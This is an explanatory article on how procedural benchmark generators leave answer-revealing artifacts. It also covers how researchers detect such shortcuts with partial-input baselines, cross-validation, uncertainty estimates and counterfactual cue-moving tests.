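# Shortcuts left in benchmarks by procedural test generators

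## How a test generator leaves patterns that reveal the answers

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI models. People wrote or collected most early benchmarks by hand. A procedural generator is a program that creates the questions instead. It samples the content of each question at random, puts it into words and computes the correct answer. With a new random seed, it makes a new set of questions with almost no extra work.

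Procedural generation spread largely because the web text that developers train language models on can include public benchmark questions and their answers, so a high score may reflect recall. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a response to this worry, since a model can hardly have memorised a question that did not exist when its training ended. The method suits subjects where a formal theory supplies the answers, such as mathematics, logic and statistics. Some current benchmarks combine a fixed set of questions with a generator. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,440 fixed problems about reasoning from rules with exceptions, so that everyone can compare models on the same problems, and the program that generates new ones of the same kind.

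A generator builds every item from the same few sampling rules and sentence patterns. An *artifact* is a regularity that comes from how the items were made and predicts the answer. A *shortcut* is a rule that uses an artifact to answer without the skill under test. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) compare shortcuts to the horse of their title, which seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it.

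*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues for a stricter definition, under which any single word that predicts the answer in a test of language understanding is a fault, even when the link is natural, as between "amazing" and favourable film reviews. For generated tests the two definitions are nearly the same, because these tests have no natural population of items and the programmer chose every frequency, knowingly or not.

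### The parts of a generator, and how each one leaks

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a generator with easily distinguished parts that makes questions about pictures of simple solids. A content sampler picks three to ten objects with random shapes, sizes, materials, colours and positions, stores them as a list, and has graphics software draw the picture. The wording comes from templates, which are fixed patterns with slots, such as "How many *colour* *material* things are there?" Putting "red" in the first slot and leaving the second empty gives one instance of the template, "How many red things are there?" The generator finds the answer by running a small program that selects the red objects in the stored list and counts them. It also rejects questions that are ambiguous or include unnecessary details. For example, "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?"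 has no single answer if several cubes are there, and it doesn't need to mention the sphere if the scene has only one cube. Multiple-choice tests also need a distractor maker, which invents the wrong options (the distractors).

The content sampler can leak the answer even when it draws everything at random. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated logic problems, each with some facts, some if-then rules and a statement that may or may not follow from them. They sampled the facts and rules first and computed the answer afterwards. The number of rules alone predicted the answer better than guessing, and most statements were provable in problems with more than 40 rules, because an extra rule can create a proof but never destroy one. The order in which a sampler builds things can also leak the answer. If it constructs the part that decides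 the answer first and numbers the components as it goes, low numbers mark that part. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about networks in which tokens move from place to place, shuffles all the labels before writing a network out to prevent this.

The fixed wording of a template can reveal its label. *TypedBench* (2026) uses a typical method. It tags each template with the facts that decide the label, such as whether the customer in a support ticket is blocked, and fills in names, amounts and dates at random. The labels follow correctly from the facts. But when those facts are fixed in each template and only details like names and dates vary, any distinctive phrase in the template predicts the label as well as the relevant sentence does. This is harmless if a model has never seen the templates, but one that has can recognise the ticket and label it without using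 the relevant sentence.

Computed answers can still be predictable because they are rarely spread evenly. The *answer prior* is how often each answer is correct for a given kind of question. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a template-based test of spatial understanding from video. The frequent answers in a group of questions are its *head answers*, and the rare ones are its *tail answers*. Bugs can also make answers predictable. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, audited two large collections of generators and found a star-placement puzzle that stored one hard-coded solution for its default size. That solution also broke the puzzle's rules. Most of the faults they list for that collection are wrong answer keys rather than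 predictable answers.

Rejecting bad items can create an artifact where none existed. Suppose a word occurs equally often with "yes" and "no", and the generator then discards a fraction *r* of the "no" items that contain it. For every "yes" item, 1 − *r* "no" items survive, so the share of "yes" among items with that word becomes

1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5 that is two thirds. Gardner and colleagues derived the formula as a model of human question writers, whose biases make some combinations of word and label rarer, but the algebra also applies to an automatic check. A solver with a time limit could easily behave this way, since ruling out every route often takes longer than finding one that works. The check can also reveal facts about the picture. Under the rule for idle references in *CLEVR*, an attentive reader can infer from a question about "the cube to the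 right of the sphere" that the scene contains at least two cubes.

A program might create distractors (wrong options) for a numerical question by adding a little to the right answer and subtracting a little from it, giving options such as 39, 42 and 46. The right answer is then always the middle value, so a test-taker can pick it without reading the question.

### A worked example: the red cube

In a hypothetical generator much simpler than any of these, every scene holds five objects. Each object is equally likely to be a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, and equally likely to be any of eight colours, independently of the others. Half of the questions are "Is there a cube?" and half are "Is there a red cube?"

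An object fails to be a cube with probability 2/3, so a scene contains at least one cube with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 86.8%. There are 3 × 8 = 24 combinations of shape and colour, and only one is a red cube, so a scene contains a red cube with probability 1 − (23/24)⁵ = 19.2%. In a thousand questions the expected counts, rounded, are these:

| Question | "Yes" is correct | "No" is correct | Correct under "short description yes, long description no" |
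| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a cube? | 434 | 66 | 434 |
| Is there a red cube? | 96 | 404 | 404 |
| Both together | 530 | 470 | 838 |

The rule in the last column gets 84% without using the scene. A designer who looks only at the totals would miss this, because the answers are 53% "yes" and 47% "no". Answering "yes" every time gets 53%, close to the *chance level* of 50%, which is the score to expect from guessing without any information about the item.

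That rule is a very small *blind model*, a model that does not receive the image or video. A blind model is one kind of *partial-input baseline*, which is a model given only part of each item to see whether it beats chance. The chance level varies between tests. For *PetriBench* it is about 25%, because yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%, make up half the weight, and questions with whole-number answers, on which guessing scores almost nothing, make up the other half. To compare tests with different chance levels, Pacchiardi and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which is the observed accuracy minus the chance accuracy, divided by one minus the chance accuracy. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. For the red-cube rule, it is (0.838 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.68.

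The designer can remove the shortcut by *balancing* within each kind of question, which means resampling the items so that the answers to each kind are more evenly spread. Here the designer would keep 66 "yes" and 66 "no" items for the cube question, and 96 of each for the red cube question. The rule's score would then drop to 50%, but the designer would lose two thirds of the items. Deleting 60 "yes" items at random would leave 470 of each answer across the whole benchmark, but the rule would still score 84%.

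Every scene with a red cube also contains a cube. As long as both questions use the same scenes, "yes" can therefore never be correct more often for the longer description than for the shorter one, however the sampler draws those scenes. The rule scores between 79% and 84% with anything from three to ten objects per scene. *CLEVR* probably has a similar description-length cue.

### What fresh items prevent, and what they do not

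Five objects with 24 possible looks each can combine in nearly eight million ways before the generator chooses their positions, so memorising the answers is infeasible. But the shortcut can be written in one line, and it scores about 84% on the items from any seed.

Clarke and colleagues, who studied the causal-reasoning question generator CLadder, likewise distinguish the danger that a model has memorised the test, which fresh items largely remove, from the danger that it has learned the generator's patterns, which remains. Koussios and colleagues concede that a model could in principle recover aspects of their own benchmark's generating procedure instead of solving the problems, because any such procedure produces a particular distribution of items. They aim only to keep simple surface features from being reliable guides to the answer.

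Brown and colleagues measured how large the effect can be by training a video model on 10,000 new questions, which they wrote using VSI-Bench's templates, about rooms that are not in the test. The model's test score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Because the model had seen none of the test items, most of the gain without video must have come from regularities that the new questions share with the test questions. The gain with video did not necessarily come from the same regularities, but anyone who saw only the scores with video would have attributed the whole gain to better spatial understanding.

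Models can encounter a generator's output before a test in several ways. Builders publish sample items and often the code. Increasingly, they also offer the generator for training, in which a model attempts new problems and receives a reward for each correct solution. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model this way and raised its success on held-out problems from 20.4% to 53.3%. Some of those problems came from task configurations and difficulty levels absent from the training, which suggests a real gain in skill, although the same program generated both the training and held-out problems.

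The way a builder divides items between training and testing affects which shortcuts still work on the test. In an *instance split*, the training and test sets share templates and differ only in their items, so a shortcut that works in training will usually work on the test. In a *template split*, the test templates never occur in training, which removes cues tied to particular wordings. It would not remove cues that don't depend on wording, such as the number of rules in a logic problem.

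### Patterns of the process, accidents of the sample, and prior knowledge

Some patterns in a released test arise by chance. Suppose 200 different words each occur in 20 yes-or-no questions, and the generator favours neither answer for any of them. About eight of those words will still have a split between yes and no answers at least as uneven as 15 to 5. Generating the test again with a new seed replaces these chance patterns with different ones, whereas the red-cube pattern appears with every seed.

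In theory, a large enough sample can distinguish an artifact from chance. If a generator discards 20% of the "no" items containing some word, the formula above gives 55.6% "yes" among the items that remain. In a hundred such items, that excess could be chance, since a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 58%. In ten thousand, anything above 51% would be significant. A larger sample from the same process therefore makes the artifact easier to detect but does not remove it, as Gardner and colleagues stress.

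A second sample is often unavailable because most benchmarks for models that take images and text come with a test set and no training set, according to Brown and colleagues. Accidents matter less than process patterns as long as the generator keeps producing new items, because a model can learn an accident only from the released items. Accidents matter a good deal in a public test whose items never change.

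Both kinds of regularity contribute to what Brown and colleagues call statistical shortcuts, which a model learns from a benchmark's questions and answers. They distinguish these from knowledge-based shortcuts, which rely on what the model learned before it was trained on the benchmark. For example, "How tall is the refrigerator?" is meant to test whether a model can judge size from a video, but refrigerators are similar enough in height that a language model can estimate the answer from its earlier training. The two kinds of shortcut also seem to depend differently on model size. On MMMU, a benchmark of knowledge-heavy questions with images, larger models in one family scored higher than smaller ones when tested without the image, which is consistent with the use of prior knowledge. On VSI-Bench, scores without the video stayed flat as model size increased, although the benchmark has strong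 statistical shortcuts.

The boundary is not sharp, because a person who knows only that the scenes are random could work out that red cubes are rarer than cubes in general, and would score 84% on the worked example without having seen any of its items. The remedies still differ. Balancing fixes the cube questions, but for the refrigerator question the designer has to find rooms with unusually sized refrigerators or ask about something whose size varies.

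## Testing what can be answered from part of the input

In the red-cube example, anyone who knew the sampling rules could find the shortcut with a calculator. Real generators can have dozens of templates, and their sampling rules interact, so testers usually look for shortcuts by experiment. They train a partial-input baseline, also called a probe, and count how many unseen items it answers correctly.

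### Early results on generated benchmarks

In Embodied Question Answering, a program wrote questions such as "What color is the car?" about simulated houses, and an agent had to find the car before answering. Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues trained a small classifier to answer from the words of the question alone in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018). *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) reports that it answered 50.3% of the test questions correctly. The four systems that moved through the house and looked around scored 39% to 46% when they started five or eleven metres from the object. When they started about one metre away, only one beat the classifier, with 53.6%.

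Giving the most frequent answer to every question scored only 17%, but Anand and colleagues got 48% by looking up each question in the training set and giving its most common answer there. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also occurred in training, where they referred to other houses. The lookup worked even though the benchmark's designers had already removed the questions with the most lopsided answers. Wu and colleagues proposed scoring the navigation as well, since a model that ignores the images makes no progress towards the object.

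The bAbI tasks are 20 sets of short stories with questions, written from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained the same network on complete items, on items with a random question and on items with a random story. On one task the network scored 91% with a random story and 93% with the right one. On another it scored 86% with a random question and 100% with the right one. With a random question it reached 50% or more on 14 of the 20 tasks, although guessing would score about 50% on any task with only two possible answers.

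### Choosing what to withhold

Tests should cover every part of an item that a model might not need. In *DecisionPivot*, Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026) audited 13 generators of decision problems, such as whether a booking can go ahead or whether a software tool will accept a request. They trained separate probes on the words of the answer options, of the question with its options, and of the case description, and they also tested the description's length. None of these predicted the answer clearly better than guessing. But for the tool requests, a rule that checks only the schema, the formal description of what the tool accepts, was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that counts words can't find that rule, because the rule compares two parts of the description. The designer therefore has to check which steps of the intended solution a model could skip, as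 well as which fields of the file it could ignore.

Deleting part of an item also changes its format, and a model may do badly for that reason alone. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) keeps the layout and replaces every word of the question with a mask symbol. Kaushik and Lipton's random questions and stories have the same purpose. For video, *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, either uses black frames or removes only the frames that show the object being asked about, leaving the rest of the room visible.

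The tester should also record exactly what the model still receives. In *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), an audit of embodied question answering, the text-only condition includes the name of the room where the object is. Scores from this condition are therefore not comparable with those of a model that sees only the question.

If the tester uses an existing model without training it, the result also depends on how readily that model answers when the input is missing. *ReVSI* asked for the sizes of objects in entirely black videos and told the models to rely on visual evidence. InternVL3.5-38B scored 48.6, against 70.2 with the real videos. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.3, against 68.6. A tester who had run only the Qwen model would have concluded that the questions can't be answered without the video. The prompt also affects the result. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that models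 do markedly worse when told that the image is missing and that they should guess than when they get the same question without that warning.

### Setting the right comparison

The lowest baseline is uniform chance, which the tester should compute for each item. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about video, items have two to seven options, and the average chance level is 31.7%. The language model GPT-5.4 scored 37.7% from the text alone, 6 points above chance. If the tester had assumed four options for every item, chance would have been 25% and the gap would have looked like almost 13 points. *Video-Index* (2026) counts the options in each item because the number a benchmark declares is sometimes wrong.

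A stricter baseline than uniform chance is the score from always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. For VSI-Bench's questions about relative direction, *ReVSI* reports 36.1% for uniform chance and 47.9% for the most frequent answer. A blind model that scored 47% on those questions would be about 11 points above chance, but it might have learned only which answer to repeat. Zhuang and colleagues use the highest of uniform chance, the share of the most common answer, and the share of the most common position for the correct option. This is a sensible default if the tester computes it separately for each question type.

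The baseline also has to use the same scoring rule as the probe. "2" is the correct answer to 53% of VSI-Bench's counting questions, but always answering "2" scores 62. VSI-Bench scores numerical answers by *mean relative accuracy*, which gives an answer a tenth of a point for each of ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, that its relative error stays under. If the true count is 3, the answer "2" is off by a third, which is under four of the limits, so it earns 0.4.

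A ratio of two accuracies can mislead if it isn't corrected for guessing. Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and report that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average. A model that scores 60% with images on a four-option multiple-choice test would keep 42% of that score by guessing every answer.

### Training the probe and scoring held-out items

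Testing a model without training it on the benchmark is quick, but it can miss the patterns that a generator creates. *OVO-S-Bench* reports text-only scores for GPT-5.4 on 13 spatial benchmarks, ranging from 42.5 points above chance on EmbSpatial-Bench to 2.2 points below chance on VSI-Bench. VSI-Bench has strong artifacts, as the previous section described, but GPT-5.4 had apparently not learned them, so its score makes VSI-Bench look like the least exploitable of the 13.

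A trained probe needs examples with answers and must be scored on different ones. Some benchmarks include a training set. Asadi and colleagues used the one for ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, to train a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions without the images. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Anyone with the generator can produce as many training items as the probe needs by using a new random seed.

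When only the test set exists, the usual method is *k-fold cross-validation*. The tester divides the items into *k* equal parts, or folds, trains the probe on all but one, and scores it on the one left out. After *k* rounds, each leaving out a different fold, every item has a score from a probe that was not trained on it.

Cross-validation can push a score below chance when the answers are exactly balanced. If the held-out fold contains more than its share of "yes", the training folds contain less than theirs, so a probe that has learned nothing and predicts the most common training answer will tend to be wrong. This may be why one of the options-only probes of Zhuang and colleagues scored 25.3% on 600 items where guessing gets 33.3%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Their items also come in groups whose members differ in one decisive detail and have different answers. If a group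 is split between folds, the probe may copy the answer from a near-identical item and get it wrong. Keeping each group in one fold, and the answer proportions equal across folds, removes both problems, which could otherwise hide a real shortcut worth a few points.

The way a benchmark is built can also cause a score below chance. On one type of question about changes to objects, GPT-5.4 scored 9.5% when given only the text, where chance is 25%. *OVO-S-Bench* attributes this to a filter that removed questions answerable from text, leaving many in which the most plausible option is wrong. A model that learned to avoid the most plausible option and guessed among the other three would score about 30%.

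### Computing the uncertainty

A score *p* on *n* independent items has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). With 1,000 yes-or-no items and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1000) = 0.0158, so the margin is about 3 points either way. A blind score of 52% would then be no evidence of a shortcut, but 56% would be good evidence. With 100 items, the margin is almost 10 points.

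Generated items are often not independent, because many questions can share one scene. In the worst case, all the questions about a scene are right or wrong together, so they count as a single item. A thousand questions about 200 scenes would then have a margin of error of 7 points instead of 3. Miller gives a formula for *clustered* standard errors, which adds the products of the deviations of every pair of items in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the simple one.

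The simple formula is also unreliable for small groups, and the title of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) gives a rough limit. *OVO-S-Bench* uses Wilson intervals for its 30 question types, some of which have fewer than 25 questions. A Wilson interval contains the true rates under which the observed score would not be surprising, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when a model gets every item wrong. The whole interval lay above the chance level for seven of the 30 types, compared with about one expected by luck.

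To compare a probe with the most-frequent-answer baseline, the tester should subtract the two scores item by item and compute the standard error of the differences. Miller shows that this gives a narrower margin of error when the two tend to succeed on the same items, which is likely here.

Another check, which makes no assumption about the formula, is to shuffle the answers among questions of the same type, retrain the probe, and repeat this a few hundred times. The real score should be higher than nearly all the shuffled scores, which reflect the answer priors and any quirks of the folds but no link between an item's text and its answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compares its findings with a similar shuffled reference. One of its warning signs applied to 20.2% of the questions in the MMStar benchmark, only 3.2 percentage points more than in the reference.

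### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues combined most of these steps in the Test-set Stress-Test, a method designers can use to check a benchmark before release. They use five-fold cross-validation to train and test the language model Qwen2-7B on the text of the questions and answer options, with no image or video. The training adjusts only a small set of added weights. The procedure took 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

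Each question gets a *bias score*, *s*(*x*). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the probe assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the mean relative accuracy of the probe's answer. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions. Brown and colleagues then subtract the *zero-shot* score, which is the same model's score before any training on the benchmark. The difference estimates how much the model learned from the other questions in the test, excluding the world knowledge it already had.

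| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

Brown and colleagues computed the differences before rounding. The gains are by far the largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks that rely on templates. CV-Bench asks about counts, positions and distances in still images. On MMMU, where models that answer correctly without the image do so mostly from prior knowledge, the probe learned almost nothing, even though GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image.

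MMStar serves as a control because its creators selected questions that need the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two would look about the same in an ordinary blind test. Training raised the model's score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions.

Some of the smaller differences depend on how answers are scored. On MMMU the change is −0.7 when measured by the probability of the correct option but +5.4 when measured by the share of questions answered correctly, so "almost nothing" could mean a few points. On CV-Bench many of the untrained model's answers began with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave these chance-level credit. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points, part of which would only reflect learning the answer format. The CV-Bench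 gain also varied from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs, while the VSI-Bench score barely changed.

The bias scores of individual questions are less stable than the averages. Brown and colleagues ranked the questions by how much training helped the language model Qwen2-7B, then repeated this with Llama-3-8B, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.58. A designer who uses the scores to decide which questions to remove may therefore remove different ones depending on the model.

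A language model's score does not show which patterns the model used, so Brown and colleagues train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, on features they wrote by hand for each question type. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor and shows how much each feature contributes. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size it scored 61.4, against 29.9 for the frequency baseline, and almost all of that came from a single feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm in their longest dimension with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so knowing the average is nearly as good as measuring. The average is of little help for ceiling lights, which average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm.

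Besides the "2" in VSI-Bench's counting questions, simple counts exposed a strong cue in CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. A book was the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention one, while a bookcase was closer in none of the 42 questions that mention one.

Hand-written features can leak the answer, because several of them are statistics of correct answers. A feature such as "how often this question's correct answer occurs with these two objects" contains the answer to the question under test. To check for such leaks, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that no feature changes.

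### Grouping the folds by scene

Drawing folds at random splits questions about the same video across folds. Suppose one question asks in what order a chair, a lamp, a sofa and a door first appear, and another asks about the lamp, the sofa, a table and a bed in the same video. If the first answer puts the lamp before the sofa, a probe trained on that answer has evidence about their order in the second question. This evidence is specific to that video, and a model taking the test normally lacks it because it never sees the answers.

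When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The frequency baseline is 34.0, so almost half of the forest's advantage depended on shared scenes. Most of the fall came from questions about order of appearance. Cues from object sizes and counts still helped, since dishwashers are about the same size in every home. The language model's gain fell from 17.9 to 17.0 points. On CV-Bench, with folds grouped by image, the forest's score fell from 56.1 to 55.7. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting scores both with and without grouping. For a generated test, questions should be grouped by whatever the program reuses, such as a picture, a story or a set of rules.

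The experiment with 10,000 new training questions avoids the problem of shared scenes because those questions were about other rooms. The video model's blind score rose by 18.8 points in that experiment, close to the 17.0 points from grouped folds. The two figures come from different models and slightly different scoring rules, so the match may be partly luck.

A designer with a working generator can train the same probe on freshly generated items and, separately, cross-validate it within the test. If training on fresh items raises the blind score as much as cross-validation does, the artifact is in the generator. If only cross-validation raises it, even with grouped folds, the pattern is probably an accident of the released items.

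## What a partial-input score proves and what it cannot

Suppose a blind model scores 84% on the red-cube questions, and a vision model given the pictures scores 91%. The conclusion that the vision model mostly answers from the wording combines three separate claims: that the data contain a cue to the answer, that the vision model could have learned the cue, and that it used the cue when it answered.

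If the blind model learned from other items of the same kind, its score shows that the cue exists and that a model can learn it by training on such items. The vision model may have had the same opportunity, depending on its training data and prompt. To find out whether it used the cue, the tester has to change the cue or the correct answer, but not both, and see which one the vision model's answers follow.

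A model can ignore a cue even when the cue helps predict the answer in its training data. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice science questions with a tag such as "(Reward: 5)" beside one option. In one version, the tag marked the correct option in half of the training questions, about twice as often as chance with four options. When they then put the tag on a wrong option, the model chose that option 5.3% of the time. In another version, the tag marked the correct option in every training question, and the model chose the wrong option with the tag 94.6% of the time.

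If the blind model wasn't trained on the items, even the existence of a cue is less certain. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often guessed the missing question and then answered it. On ARC, these guesses matched the real question in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of cases where it didn't. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, but inferring the question from the options is clearly different from knowing that "2" is usually right.

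### A cue that neither half of the input reveals

A partial-input baseline can also fail on a benchmark that is trivial to cheat on. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second sentence (the hypothesis), conflicts with it, or does neither. These three labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral.

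They began with an absurd dataset. They copied each item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A model that sees only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different answers, so it can't beat 33%. A model that sees the whole item can read off the answer. A premise-only baseline would catch this at once, so they then built a version that defeats both baselines. It adds one of the code words A, C and E to the premise and one of B, D and F to the hypothesis:

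| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once. If the nine pairs are equally common, a model given only one code word still has three equally likely answers. A model given both words can look up the answer without understanding either sentence. In ordinary sentences, the rest of the hypothesis may contain other cues, so Feng and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the nine pairs of code words are the entire dataset. In that case, accuracy is 33% with either half alone and 100% with the full input.

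No generator would insert code words, but one could easily produce a cue with the same structure. For example, a generator might write stories in which people carry a ball between rooms, then ask questions such as "Is the ball in the kitchen?" There are ten rooms, each story mentions three of them, and the ball ends up in one of those three. For a "yes" item, the generator asks about the room the ball is in. For a "no" item, it picks one of the other nine at random, and only two of those nine appear in the story. The rule "say yes if the story mentions the room" is therefore right on every "yes" item and on seven ninths of the "no" items, or 89% of all items if the two kinds are equally common. The question alone gives 50%, since each room occurs equally often with both answers. The story alone also gives 50%.

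Human-written data contain similar cues. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of weaknesses in language inference data, reproduces a count of the pairs in one dataset whose sentences share their words. Of these pairs, 2,158 were entailments and 261 were not.

Feng and colleagues also looked for hidden cues in SNLI, a large inference dataset with human-written hypotheses. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. For example, given the word "camera", the classifier correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because people in SNLI's premises tend to smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a human reader. But the noun could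 also be weak evidence about the scene, so the gain is a less clear-cut example of an artifact than the code words.

A score at chance therefore shows only that one probe, trained on a certain number of items, found no usable pattern in the part it received. The benchmark may still contain shortcuts. It also helps to test a probe that receives the whole item but is restricted so that it can't do the task properly. Schlegel and colleagues describe models that read each document separately and still answer many questions that were supposed to require combining several documents. For the ball stories, the designer could train a classifier whose only input is whether the story mentions the room in the question.

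### Cues that full-input models do not need

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model given the full input relies on whatever a partial-input baseline found. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. They then took test items that simple models could answer from the hypothesis alone or by counting words, and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise put her in a green field, and the new one had the ox carrying her through the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and get most of the edited items wrong.

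The full-input model got 76% to 90% of the edited items right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for items that changed from neutral to entailment. Each figure comes from 50 items, so the margin of error is up to 14 points, though 42% is still well below the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 items from a related task with only two labels, where any error means that the model gave the old answer. It did so on about a quarter of them, compared with an 18% error rate on the ordinary test. The model clearly used the premise on most items, but the paper's title is too strong, as Srikanth and Rudinger themselves say in the discussion that models overcome the artifacts "in many, but not all, cases."

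Editing premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated it by swapping in the premise of a randomly chosen item. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that originally answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. They made five swaps per item and reported how often the answer changed. They also adapted the test to other tasks, such as question answering, where a question paired with the wrong passage should have no answer.

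| Data | Partial-input score above the most frequent answer | How often full-input models changed their answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI (inference) | 20 to 30 points | 47% to 82% |
| Three reading tests | 32 to 71 points | more than 95% |

The cues were stronger in the reading tests, yet the full-input models depended on them less. A partial-input score was therefore a poor guide to how much these models relied on the cues. On datasets where partial-input models gained less than 10 points, nearly all full-input models changed their answers almost every time.

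The random swap has to change the correct answer, so Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped items per dataset by hand. The expected change was right for 92% to 100% of them. They left out SNLI because "neutral" was right for only 70% of its swapped items. Its sentences come from image captions and often seem to describe the same person. A model can also pass the test by looking for words that the two sentences share, since it will find few in a random pair and change its answer. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to the training data of the model T5-large, its rate of changed answers on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned to recognise unrelated sentences while still using the cue for related ones.

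For multiple-choice tests, the tester can pair two questions that have the same options but different correct answers, so that a model that sees only the options scores exactly 50%. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, assembled 820 such questions from existing commonsense tests. They found that 12 language models ranked almost the same on these as on the original questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This supports the original ranking but is weaker evidence for the scores, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model had gained equally from the options.

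### Moving the cue while the answer stays put

Removing a cue is a weaker test for a shortcut than moving it to a wrong answer. In their main experiment, Jia and Wu trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on commonsense questions in which a tag always marked the correct option. Without the tag, the models still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy, so a tester who only removed it would have seen little sign of a problem. When the tag was on a wrong option, they chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions. Models trained on the same questions without tags chose the tagged wrong option on 12% to 16%.

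Xu and Gao (2026) ran this kind of test in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, using an automatically generated benchmark. The benchmark contains logs of AI agents, and a judge model has to name the step where the agent went wrong. The benchmark's builders created each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In one set of 311 logs, from an agent playing a household text game, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore gives the right answer in 310 of them.

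Xu and Gao filled the empty fields with plausible reasoning about the task, which moved the cue to the final step and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1's score fell from 58.8% to 54.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 57.2% to 48.2%. None of the 361 correct answers the two models had given at the old cue moved to the final step. So neither model had been following the cue, although doing so would have given it a nearly perfect score.

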